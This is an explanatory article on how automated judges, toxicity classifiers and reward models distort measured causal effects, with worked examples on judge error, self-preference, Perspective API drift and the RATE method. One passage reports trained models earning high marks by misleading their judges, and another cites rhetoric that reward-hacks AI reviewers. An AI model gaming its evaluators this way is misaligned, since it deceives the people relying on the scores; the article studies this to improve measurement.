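# Causal effects measured with an automated judge

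## What changes when an automated judge measures the outcome

An automated judge is a program whose output is used in place of a human assessment. It may be a classifier that flags toxic comments, a reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, or a language model that follows written instructions to mark answers as pass or fail. In development economics, it may be a statistical model that predicts a household's food security from its phone records. Human assessment is slow and expensive, so a judge is often the only affordable way to get an outcome for every case in a large experiment.

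In many experiments that use an automated judge, researchers change one thing, such as a prompt or a cash payment, have the judge score the results, and report the difference as a causal effect on toxicity, honesty or welfare. Strictly, they have measured a causal effect on the judge's score. The two effects are sometimes close, but they can have opposite signs even when the experiment is otherwise flawless.

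### One experiment, two effects

Suppose a company runs a support chatbot and has a candidate replacement for it, say the same model with a rewritten prompt. The old version is the control arm and the new version the treated arm, an arm being one of the conditions that an experiment compares. The property the company cares about is whether a reply resolves the customer's ticket correctly. (Whether correct replies lead to the business results the company hopes for is a separate question, about surrogates.)

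Each ticket has two potential outcomes. Z₀ is 1 if the old version's reply would be good, meaning it would resolve the ticket, and 0 otherwise. Z₁ is defined the same way for the new version. A live customer gets only one reply, so nobody sees both outcomes, but the company can still estimate the average treatment effect. This is E[Z₁] − E[Z₀], the share of good replies if every ticket went to the new version minus the share if every ticket went to the old one. If a coin flip decides which version answers each ticket, each arm receives a random sample of all tickets, even if the company doesn't know what makes a ticket hard. The share of good replies in each arm therefore estimates the share that version would achieve across all tickets.

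When a language model replaces the human reader, it marks each reply pass or fail, and that mark is the score. Each ticket then has a second pair of potential outcomes, J₀ and J₁, which are the marks the model would give the old version's reply and the new version's reply. Because a coin flip still decides which version answers each ticket, the difference in pass rates between the arms is an unbiased estimate of E[J₁] − E[J₀], the judged effect. But the company asked about E[Z₁] − E[Z₀], the true effect, and its data contain no Z.

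Randomisation makes the tickets comparable between the arms, but the judge also reads the replies, and randomisation can't make those comparable because the treatment is meant to change them. The same holds if the company runs both versions on one set of stored tickets instead of using live customers.

In *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, the political scientists Fu and Green (2025) separately assume that the treatment is independent of the potential outcomes and that it is independent of the measurement error. Random assignment guarantees the first but not the second, which depends on the measuring instrument. Fu and Green also note that three standard textbooks on causal inference, one co-written by Green, offer no sustained formal treatment of how to measure outcomes. The models in those books assume that the recorded outcome is the outcome of interest.

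A sequel, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects on Latent Outcomes* (Fu and Green, 2026), argues that an outcome such as political trust or mental health has no natural unit, so the choice of measurement becomes part of the definition of the effect. This is a concern for scores for "honesty" or "harmfulness", but it matters less for support tickets. A careful person could settle most of those cases, so it makes sense to ask how often the judge gets them wrong.

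### When the judge is equally accurate in both arms

Two numbers describe the errors of a pass/fail judge. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of good replies that the judge passes. Specificity (Sp) is the share of bad replies that it fails. If a share p of an arm's replies are good, the judge passes Se·p of them correctly and adds some of the bad ones by mistake:

judged pass rate = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

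*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a Spotify paper on when companies can skip live tests, gives illustrative numbers for a support agent. The true pass rate is 63% for the old version and 65% for the new one. The judge passes 90% of good replies (a sensitivity of 0.90) and 5% of bad ones (a specificity of 0.95). Out of 10,000 replies from the old version, it passes 5,670 of the 6,300 good ones and 185 of the 3,700 bad ones, for a judged pass rate of 58.55%. The same calculation gives 60.25% for the new version, so the judged effect is +1.7 percentage points, while the true effect is +2.0.

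The formula explains the gap once its terms are rearranged, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), into (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)·p. The first part is a floor of mistaken passes. It is the same in both arms, so it cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is

judged effect = (Se + Sp − 1) × true effect

Here the factor is 0.85, so the measured effect is 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.7. For any judge that is better than guessing but still makes errors, the factor lies between 0 and 1, so the measured effect is smaller than the true effect but has the same sign.

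Random errors in a pass/fail judge don't average out as a noisy thermometer's do. The thermometer errs both above and below the true temperature, but the judge can only err downwards on a good reply and upwards on a bad one. Its errors therefore always depend on the truth, and they bring the measured pass rates of the two arms closer together.

The shrinkage can be severe. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models as judges of feedback on 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. At rates like these, the factor is about 0.2, so a real improvement of ten points would appear as roughly two.

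A judge can also get the average right for one system and still mismeasure a change in accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. Its raw pass rate is too high for systems below 75% true accuracy, too low for systems above it, and exactly right at 75%. A team that checked this judge on a 75% system would see no error in the pass rate. If the system then improved to 85%, the pass rate would rise only to 81%.

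Equal error also costs statistical power, because a smaller effect needs more data. In Schultzberg's example the company needs about 45% more tickets to detect the gain from the judge's marks than from perfect labels. *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records* works out the same cost for a randomised trial of 2,512 people whose outcome, a recorded conversation about the patient's goals of care, comes from software that reads medical notes. With perfect reading the trial could detect a difference of 5.4 points at the usual 80% power. With sensitivity and specificity both at 80%, the detectable difference rises but stays under ten points. (Dividing 5.4 by the factor of 0.6 gives 9.)

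A judge's errors affect ratios differently from differences. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* gives the example of a trial in which 80% of treated patients and 40% of controls respond, a difference of 40 points and a ratio of 2. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and perfect specificity, the difference falls to 32 points but the ratio stays at 2. If it has perfect sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8, the difference also falls to 32 points, but the ratio drops to 1.6. A study that reports "twice as many" therefore depends on its judge's specificity in a way that a study reporting a difference in points does not.

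### When accuracy differs between the arms

Suppose next that the new version writes in a style the judge handles slightly worse, so that the judge's sensitivity on the new version's replies is 0.87 and everything else stays as before. The judge now passes 5,655 of the 6,500 good replies and the same 175 bad ones, for a pass rate of 58.30%. The old version's pass rate was 58.55%, so the judge measures a loss of 0.25 points when the true change is a gain of 2.0 points.

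This is arm-dependent error: judge error whose rate differs between the arms. To get the general formula, write the judged pass rate of each arm with its own sensitivity and specificity (subscript 0 for control, 1 for treated) and subtract:

judged effect = (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1) × true effect + (Se₁ − Se₀)·p₁ − (Sp₁ − Sp₀)(1 − p₁)

The first term is the shrunken effect from before. The rest does not contain the true effect and, in the example, equals −0.03 × 0.65, or −1.95 points, compared with +1.7 points from the first term.

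The extra term is dangerous because it multiplies the drop in sensitivity by the share of all replies that are good, sixty-five in a hundred, whereas the chatbot's improvement amounts to only two tickets in a hundred. A small change in the judge's accuracy can therefore outweigh a respectable change in the product, especially when the effect under study is small. Here a sensitivity gap of 2.6 points hides the gain completely, and a wider gap makes the improvement look like a decline.

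The same term can produce a judged effect when the true effect is zero. Suppose both versions have a true pass rate of 63%, but the new one writes more confident replies, so the judge fails 90% of its bad replies instead of 95%. Out of 10,000 replies from each version, the judge passes 370 bad ones from the new version and 185 from the old. The judged effect is +1.85 points, slightly more than the +1.7 points that the judge with equal accuracy on both versions gave for a real improvement.

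| Per 10,000 replies | Old version | New version, equal error | New version, sensitivity 0.87 | No true effect, specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 6,300 | 6,500 | 6,500 | 6,300 |
| Good replies passed | 5,670 | 5,850 | 5,655 | 5,670 |
| Bad replies passed | 185 | 175 | 175 | 370 |
| Judged pass rate | 58.55% | 60.25% | 58.30% | 60.40% |
| True effect (points) | – | +2.0 | +2.0 | 0 |
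| Judged effect (points) | – | +1.70 | −0.25 | +1.85 |

The company sees only the judged pass rates. With human labels on replies from both arms, it could estimate the judge's accuracy in each arm and correct the judged effect. Without them, it can only assume a limit on how much that accuracy differs between the arms. Schultzberg shows that if sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most three points, a judged effect of −0.25 is compatible with any true effect from −3.8 to +3.2 points, so the true effect could be positive or negative.

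### Why a larger sample does not help

A 95% confidence interval describes the uncertainty from sampling the tickets. As the number of tickets grows, the interval narrows around whatever value the procedure is estimating. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.87 in the treated arm, that value is −0.25. The intervals below are what a typical experiment would report at each sample size.

| Tickets per arm | Typical 95% interval for the judged effect (points) | Contains the true +2.0? |
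|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −4.6 to +4.1 | yes |
| 10,000 | −1.6 to +1.1 | no |
| 100,000 | −0.7 to +0.2 | no |
| 1,000,000 | −0.4 to −0.1 | no |

The small experiment's confidence interval is wide enough to include the true effect, but the largest experiment would give the company high statistical confidence in the wrong conclusion, that its better chatbot is worse.

Schultzberg considers a slightly different setting, with a true control pass rate of 60%, a true gain of 1.6 points and 1,000 tasks per arm. The same three-point loss of sensitivity then makes the observed difference negative 58% of the time. With a judge that is equally accurate in both arms, sampling noise alone would make it negative around 27% of the time. As the number of tasks grows, the 27% falls towards zero and the 58% rises towards 100%.

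### An old problem in a new field

Epidemiologists have dealt with this arithmetic for decades under the name of misclassification, which is non-differential when the error rates are the same in the groups compared and differential when they are not. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* classes misclassification as a systematic error, one that would persist in an infinitely large study. *Use of diagnostic likelihood ratio of outcome to evaluate misclassification bias*, which concerns studies that use medical databases, applies the formula for the judged pass rate to a test group and a control group, and notes that anyone who assumes equal error in the two should justify it.

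In language research, Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) warned in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* that researchers cannot treat a classifier's output as ground truth in a causal analysis, because its errors may bias later estimates. In their experiments the classifier mismeasures the treatment, and the paper has no example of a mismeasured outcome. One experiment estimated how the positivity of a Yelp review affected the chance that other users would flag it as useful, using a classifier to infer from the text whether the review was positive. The correction they tried was unstable because it divides by estimated probabilities that can be very small, which sometimes produced huge over-corrections. On synthetic data, where the classifier was nearly perfect, the uncorrected estimate did better.

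Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six language models 180 questions about invented films, cities and scientists. Follow-up prompts either asked the model to reconsider or put pressure on it, and an automatic pipeline marked whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented subject. The pipeline did well on the usual test, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of the judge's positive marks that are correct. But the share of responses without unsupported claims that the pipeline wrongly marked as having them ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across individual arms.

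Those extremes rest on one error among 38 responses and seven among 21, and a formal test did not rule out equal rates. The stronger evidence comes from 300 matched cases, in which a separate rater labelled the same model's responses to the same question under different prompts. A prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims over the neutral prompt by 9.3 points according to the pipeline, but by 2.3 points (interval −3.2 to +7.8) according to the rater. The pipeline had therefore overstated the effect by 7.0 points (interval 1.3 to 12.8). Two other comparisons kept their direction under the rater's labels, and one of them was almost unchanged at about −16 points.

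One weakness, which Crayton acknowledges, is that the rater is itself a language model. A second model agreed with it on the 2.3 points, but they could both be wrong in the same way. The study shows that changing the rater can change a particular comparison even when the overall score is high, but it cannot show which rater is right.

### How a treatment changes the judge's accuracy

The judge's sensitivity probably differs between arms most often because the treatment changes the style, length or topic of what the judge reads, and the judge is better at some kinds of text than at others. Suppose it recognises 95% of good short replies and 85% of good long ones, no matter which version wrote them. If half of the old version's good replies are long, the judge's sensitivity in that arm is 0.90. If the rewritten prompt makes four in five good replies long, the sensitivity is 0.87, which is the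 figure that turned +2.0 into −0.25. The bias comes from the mix of replies. This judge would give the same reply the same mark in either arm, so hiding which version wrote it would not reduce the bias.

Crayton describes a variant of this problem in pipelines where simple rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the ambiguous ones. If a prompt makes more responses ambiguous, the language model scores more of them, which changes the rate of scoring errors in that prompt's arm.

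The second route applies when the judge is a language model and one arm contains text by that model or a close relative. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured self-preference on criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text avoids commas or whether code passes a test. They counted how often the judge marked a criterion as met when the output had failed it, which is one minus specificity, calculated separately by author. Judges could be more than 50% more likely to make this mistake when the output was their own. In the chatbot example, a rise in mistaken passes from 5% to 7.5% would add 0.9 points to the treated arm without any real improvement.

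One of their results shows that an accurate judge can still favor its own output. On the coding benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most accurate of twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. But it was also about twenty times as likely to pass a failed test when the code was its own, the largest such ratio of the twelve. Because GPT-5 made few errors, the effect in points is far smaller than that ratio suggests. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, where the reference was a majority vote of five models, self-preference shifted scores by up to about ten points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were among the most affected.

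Self-preference is hard to measure because a model may rate its own text highly when that text is in fact better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that the obvious statistic, a judge's support for its own model family minus its support for the others, mostly tracked the quality of the family's answers. When they held the answers fixed and changed the judge, judges from all four families tested gave their own family's answers between 3.4 and 8.4 points of extra support. The effect remained after they controlled for human preferences between the same answers. The models tested were older open-weight models.

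Other studies find less self-preference. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that Claude and GPT judges score their own families higher after an adjustment for quality, while Llama and Mistral judges do not. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores from its judges' scores and found no family preference in any of three families. Self-preference thus seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a researcher has to check for it in each comparison. Hiding the author's name does not replace that check. In the medical comparisons of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), anonymity removed only about 8% of the bias. Awuni and colleagues offer a partial explanation: judges tend to favor text that is predictable to them, and hiding the name does not make the text less predictable.

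In the third route, the treatment comes from a search for high scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to score highly with one judge, then scored the results with a stronger one. When the training judge did not reason before marking, most of the models eventually reached its top mark, while their marks from the stronger judge fell. Models trained with judges that reasoned first also scored well with the stronger judge. But when the researchers read the outputs of one such model, they found that it earned its marks by misleading both judges. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards, including outputs it rewards by mistake. The treatment therefore makes the judge's specificity collapse in the treated arm, and accuracy measured before training does not predict specificity afterward.

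A milder form of this happens without any training. A team that drafts fifty prompts and keeps the one with the highest judged pass rate selects partly for better replies and partly for replies the judge wrongly passes.

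## Editing text and reading a classifier's score: toxicity and reward

The chatbot's new prompt changed many things about its replies at once. In a narrower experiment, researchers edit one word or trait of a text, have a model such as a toxicity classifier score the text before and after, and report the difference as the causal effect of the edit. If they want to know what makes text toxic, the classifier's errors become errors in their answer, but if they want to know what the classifier responds to, the change in its score is the answer.

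A detoxification method from 2023 and a test of reward models from 2025 use almost the same procedure for these two purposes.

### How Causally Fair Language scored a word

Early large language models readily produced insults and slurs, so researchers used toxicity classifiers to train them not to. But words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in abusive comments, so the classifiers learned to score the words themselves as toxic, and the detoxified models became worse at writing about the people those words describe. To fix this, Madhavan, Garg and colleagues (2023) proposed Causally Fair Language (*CFL*), which scores a word by how much it adds to a sentence's toxicity instead of how often it appears in toxic sentences.

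The procedure starts with a sentence that contains the word and masks (hides) the word. A language model trained to fill gaps proposes likely replacements. A classifier then gives each version of the sentence a probability of being toxic, and the word's effect in that sentence is the original's probability minus the average for the replacements. Averaging over all the sentences in a dataset that contain the word gives its average treatment effect:

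ATE(w) = E_s [ f(s) − E_w′ f(s with w′ in place of w) ]

Here f is the classifier's probability, s runs over the sentences that contain the word w, and w′ runs over the replacements.

The paper illustrates this with a sentence that calls people of one gender stupid. The scores come from Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017.

| Word replaced | Original score | Scores with replacements | Average | Effect of the word |
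|---|---|---|---|---|
| the gender term | 0.92 | 0.90 (another gender), 0.86 ("many") | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| "stupid" | 0.92 | 0.04 ("smart"), 0.06 ("beautiful") | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The edit attributes nearly all of the toxicity to "stupid". Counting which words appear in toxic sentences would have attributed part of it to the gender term.

For the method itself, Madhavan and colleagues used three classifiers built on HateBERT, a language model adapted to detect abusive language. The classifiers detect abuse, hate and offence. Some of the resulting scores were:

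| Word | Abuse | Hate | Offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Muslim | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Black | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Hindu | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Hispanic | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

They stored the scores in a lookup table, scored each sentence by either the highest or the sum of its words' scores, and trained the language models GPT-2 and OPT to write low-scoring sentences. They then had each model continue 100,000 sentence openings 25 times each. According to Perspective, the share of non-toxic openings that led OPT to produce at least one toxic continuation fell from 23.7% to 12.0%. The share for toxic openings stayed at 96.6%.

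The 0.11 for "women" is a real causal effect. Replacing the word with likely alternatives lowers the hate classifier's probability by 0.11 on average in the sentences used, and anyone with the same classifier and data could repeat the intervention. The choice of gap-filling model matters little for most words. When the researchers swapped one model for another, only 2% of words changed their score by more than 0.2, though that is a large margin for identity terms whose scores are all below 0.12. But no person read the edited sentences, so the 0.11 doesn't show whether people would find the originals more hateful than the edited versions.

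### What the averaging removes and what it leaves

Madhavan and colleagues present their scores as free of spurious correlation, which is true of correlation that comes from the surrounding words. Suppose "Muslim" often appears next to slurs, and the classifier responds only to the slurs. Replacing "Muslim" leaves the slurs in place, so the classifier's probability doesn't change and the word correctly scores zero.

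Suppose instead that the classifier has learned to add 0.20 to any sentence containing "gay", whatever else the sentence contains. The following figures are invented:

| Sentence | Score with "gay" | Average score with replacements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| My gay neighbour waters our plants. | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| A gay couple bought the bakery. | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| My gay neighbour is an idiot. | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

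The average difference in score is 0.20. If people find each sentence equally toxic with and without the word, the true effect is zero and the whole 0.20 is the classifier's bias. If f(s) = h(context) + b when the word is present and h(context) when it is absent, subtracting the two scores leaves b.

In a follow-up, *Causal ATE Mitigates Unintended Bias in Controlled Text Generation*, Madhavan and Wadhawan (2023) offered a proof that the method limits this problem. If a word appears in toxic text without making it toxic, its causal score, the average drop in the classifier's score when the word is replaced, is at most 0.25. The proof concerns a simple classifier that gives each word a score p, the share of its sentences labeled toxic, and gives each sentence the score of its highest-scoring word. It assumes that every toxic sentence with the word also contains a higher-scoring word, and that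 the replacement never scores higher than the rest of the sentence. In the toxic sentences, the higher-scoring word sets the score, so replacing the original word changes nothing. In the remaining sentences, a share 1 − p, replacing it lowers the score by at most p. The average drop is therefore at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.25.

The bound depends mostly on the assumption about a worse word. That assumption rules out sentences that were labelled toxic because of the identity term, but whether such sentences exist is the question at issue. The bound is also loose, since the correct score for a harmless word is about zero. In experiments with seven classifiers, the method gave "gay" a score between 0.11 and 0.22, far below the 0.37 to 1.00 that the classifiers themselves gave it, so the method does reduce the bias. But three small neural networks gave "Black" a score of zero, and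 the method raised it to between 0.06 and 0.10. According to the abstract, the method can solve the bias problem, but the limitations section acknowledges that it doesn't eliminate the bias.

Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, measured how far a word's effect on a classifier's score can be from its true effect. They put a marker word in front of real online comments and redrew the toxicity labels so that the marker had a known effect on them. They then trained classifiers on these data and switched the marker on and off to see how the scores changed. When almost every kind of comment came with only one setting of the marker, estimates of a true 10-point effect were off by an average of 8 points with one classifier and 15 with another. When the two settings overlapped more, the error fell to about one point. A classifier's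 scores can thus give the wrong effect for a word even on the labels it was trained on, because its training data seldom include the same text with and without the word.

Their correction uses the human labels to adjust for the classifier's mistakes. On a real dataset of comments, the estimated effect on the toxicity label was 15 points for "racist", roughly zero for "guys" and 22 points for "gay". Bansal and Sharma read the last figure as a sign of bias among the people who labelled the comments. If so, a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would still penalise the word.

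### Whether a second classifier is independent evidence

Madhavan and colleagues trained their models against HateBERT and tested them with Perspective, a different classifier that is unlikely to share all of HateBERT's mistakes. The fall from 23.7% to 12.0% is therefore good evidence that the training did more than exploit those mistakes.

But the second classifier can't catch mistakes that both make. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests. Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that hate-speech detectors overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minorities. If both classifiers flag harmless sentences about gay people, a model that stops writing such sentences gets better scores from both, though a human reader would see no reduction in toxicity. The two classifiers are also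 connected through their data, since some of the sentences used to compute the word scores came from a Jigsaw competition. Madhavan and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation among their limitations.

### What human raters found

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind had already carried out such an evaluation in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), where they detoxified a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. They removed training documents that Perspective scored as toxic, and the strictest version of this filter kept only 22% of the training data. They also filtered the model's outputs with a separate classifier, so as not to use Perspective for both filtering and evaluating them, and tried a method called PPLM, which steers the model's internal state as it generates text. Combining the methods cut the share of non-toxic openings for which Perspective scored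 at least one of 25 continuations as toxic from 44% to 1%.

The human check used 300 continuations per setting, oversampling the high-scoring range and using weights to compensate. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. Agreement between raters was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The raters confirmed that detoxification reduced toxicity, and settings with lower average Perspective scores mostly had lower average human scores too. But among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, the raters found far fewer toxic than expected from the scores, and stronger detoxification widened the gap. After the strongest methods, most of the continuations that Perspective marked as likely toxic were false positives. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the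 word "gay".

The rise in false alarms could come from toxic text becoming rarer, even if Perspective's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Suppose it always catches 80% of toxic text and wrongly flags 5% of clean text. If 10% of 10,000 continuations are toxic, it flags 800 toxic and 450 clean ones, so its precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 64%. If detoxification cuts the toxic share to 1%, it flags 80 toxic and 495 clean ones, and its precision falls to 14%.

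Once most flags are false alarms, a further method can lower the score substantially just by removing them. A step that only stopped the strictly filtered model from using the word "gay" could cut its flagged continuations by up to 30%, even if every one of them were harmless. Perspective would then flag a smaller share of clean text in the treated arm than in the control arm, which is arm-dependent error. Welbl and colleagues say, more cautiously, that it is unclear whether further reductions in the score would reduce toxicity as people judge it.

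Their detoxified models also became worse at predicting text about women and minority ethnic groups, a cost that a toxicity score does not register.

### Dialect

Dialect can bias the score in the same way, because a treatment may change the dialect a model writes in. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises the early evidence. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The same year, Davidson and colleagues found this bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets. Part of the bias comes from the labels, since people were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

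The problem persists in classifiers that researchers still use. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a popular open model, toxic-bert, gave African American English an average toxicity score 1.8 times as high as standard American English, and an average "identity hate" score 8.8 times as high. These ratios would overstate the bias if the two sets of texts also differed in content.

Welbl and colleagues also compared scores with human ratings here. They prompted their models with tweets in African American English and in what they call White Aligned English.

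| Measure | Model | African American English prompts | White Aligned English prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective: at least one toxic continuation in 25 | standard | 72% | 59% |
| Perspective: at least one toxic continuation in 25 | filtered training data | 22% | 14% |
| Human raters: average toxicity (standard error) | standard | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Human raters: average toxicity (standard error) | filtered training data | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

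They conclude that people found similar levels of toxicity where the automatic scores suggested a difference. The comparison is weaker than it looks. The Perspective rows count openings with at least one toxic continuation in 25, which magnifies small differences. If every opening carried the same risk, rates of 72% and 59% would mean that about 5.0% and 3.5% of single continuations were toxic, a gap of 1.5 points. The human ratings cover 100 continuations per cell and have standard errors of 2 to 4 points, which are too large to detect that gap. The ratings are compatible with a bias in Perspective, but the main evidence for one comes from the studies of classifiers.

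### When the instrument changes or disappears

Perspective will be available only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped considering new access requests after February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool.

The closure affects a large body of research. Hartmann and colleagues sorted 223 papers by how they used Perspective. Of these, 83 evaluated Perspective itself and 140 used it as an instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Some of these papers claimed to measure hate speech or political incivility, which Jigsaw had not designed the toxicity score to measure. In one check that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective reached an F1 of at most 0.33 against human judgements of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress.

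Perspective's scores changed even while the service was running, because Jigsaw retrained it without always telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the collection of sentence openings used in the experiments above. By the scores published in 2020, 21,744 openings were toxic, but by the February 2023 scores, only 11,676 were. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd although its text had not changed.

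An experiment that scores one arm in 2020 and the other in 2023 would therefore find a large "detoxification" even with no treatment. A similar problem affects the table in which Madhavan and colleagues compare their method, Causally Fair Language, with earlier ones. The table uses the PPLM figures published in 2020, when untreated GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 48% of non-toxic openings. When Madhavan and colleagues scored untreated GPT-2 themselves, the figure was 17.9%. They note that the methods were tested on different subsets of the openings, so the version of Perspective may not explain the whole gap. PPLM's 17% looks worse than the 10.8% of their best GPT-2 model, but PPLM started from 48% and Causally Fair Language from 17.9%.

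Scoring both arms on the same day prevents this error. Another version of the classifier could still measure a different effect, because an update can change the two arms' scores by different amounts. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored six models and detoxification techniques, most kept their relative positions, but one technique scored as more toxic relative to the rest than before, and another as less toxic. They advise researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore older outputs before comparing them with new ones.

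After December that advice will be impossible to follow. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so others can still study the classifier's errors on those texts. But nobody will be able to score new texts with Perspective, so researchers won't be able to compare a new treatment with an old control on Perspective scores. Researchers who kept their texts can rescore both arms with another classifier or have people rate a sample. If the texts were never released, other researchers will have only the published score.

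### RATE: measuring what a reward model responds to

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, also edit text and compare scores, but they study the model that gives the scores. Developers use reward models to train chatbots, and if a reward model favours long answers whatever their content, the chatbots will learn to ramble. Measuring how much length changes the reward requires no human labels, because the effect being measured is on the model's own score.

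The simplest approach, comparing the average reward of long and short answers, doesn't isolate the effect of length because long answers also differ in other ways and may be better written. An improvement is to have a language model rewrite each answer to be longer or shorter and "change *nothing* else". But language models also correct typos, add formatting and smooth the tone, and comparing the original with its rewrite counts all these changes as effects of length.

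Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting each text twice, first to reverse the trait and then to reverse it back. They compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original, so both texts in the comparison have been through the same tidying.

To see when this works, suppose the reward is A(trait) + B(side features), where the side features are everything else the rewriter may disturb. The original text has the trait and side features u. The first rewrite removes the trait and leaves side features u′, and the second restores the trait and leaves side features u″.

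- Original minus first rewrite: A(1) − A(0) + B(u) − B(u′)
- Second rewrite minus first rewrite: A(1) − A(0) + B(u″) − B(u′)

B(u) and B(u′) differ systematically whenever the rewriter tidies up the text. The method's main assumption is that the rewriter's side changes don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the trait, in which case B(u′) and B(u″) are equal on average. The method also assumes that the reward is additive, meaning that the side features don't alter how much the trait affects the reward.

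To test the method, the researchers needed a trait whose true effect they knew. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its reward, and inserted typos only into reviews that do. In one example, a review full of typos had a reward of −7.6. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and corrected the typos without being asked, and the reward rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to restore the vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the reward stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate of the vowel's effect, which compares the original with the first rewrite, is therefore −2.0. The double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

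This test suited the method because GPT-4o corrects nearly all typos in both directions of rewriting, as the method requires. A second test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier's score as the researchers made long reviews increasingly likely to be positive. The estimate from a simple comparison of averages closely followed this artificial correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift.

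On real reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects of length than the simple comparison, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the models' "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of how people measured it. Eight randomly drawn examples in the paper illustrate this. One is a short, uncapitalised answer about video games with a reward of 0.117. The longer rewrite gets 0.155, but the version shortened again still gets 0.147, so most of the gain came from tidying the text rather than lengthening it. Over the eight examples, the average effect of length was 0.019 with the single rewrite and 0.002 with the double rewrite. Eight texts are far too few for an estimate, but they agree with the paper's full results.

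The suggestion about length bias assumes that side changes are the same in both directions, which is doubtful for length. A model may add examples and qualifications when it lengthens an answer but delete different things when it shortens one, and these changes would not cancel out. Whether they count as side changes depends on what "longer" means, which has to be defined in the rewriting instruction. The researchers accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective. They also found that some traits made no sense for some texts. For example, when asked to restore the original negative tone of a neutral question about folding clothes, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size".

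Later work shows why comparing a rewrite with its original remains risky. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) had language models rewrite scientific papers to change their rhetoric and AI reviewers rate the results. Among papers that originally rated 3 or below, GPT-5.5's ratings rose by 0.50 after rewrites in the positive direction on novelty and by 0.42 after those in the negative direction. Both kinds of rhetoric seem to help when compared with the originals, but the difference between them is 0.08. Some of the shared rise may be regression to the mean, since papers picked for low ratings tend to do better on a second reading. Comparing the two rewrites with each other removes that too.

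### From sensitivity to bias

A property's effect on a reward model's score is a "bias" only if the property should not affect the score. If longer answers really are more helpful, a reward model should score them higher. RATE measures the effect but does not determine whether it is justified.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, deal with this by making edits that should not change an answer's quality. Some edits only add a label, such as a note that the answer came from GPT-4 or that 92% of reviewers found it helpful. The answer itself stays the same, so any change in its score is unwarranted. For two kinds of edit that reword the answer, the researchers had people check that its quality had not changed.

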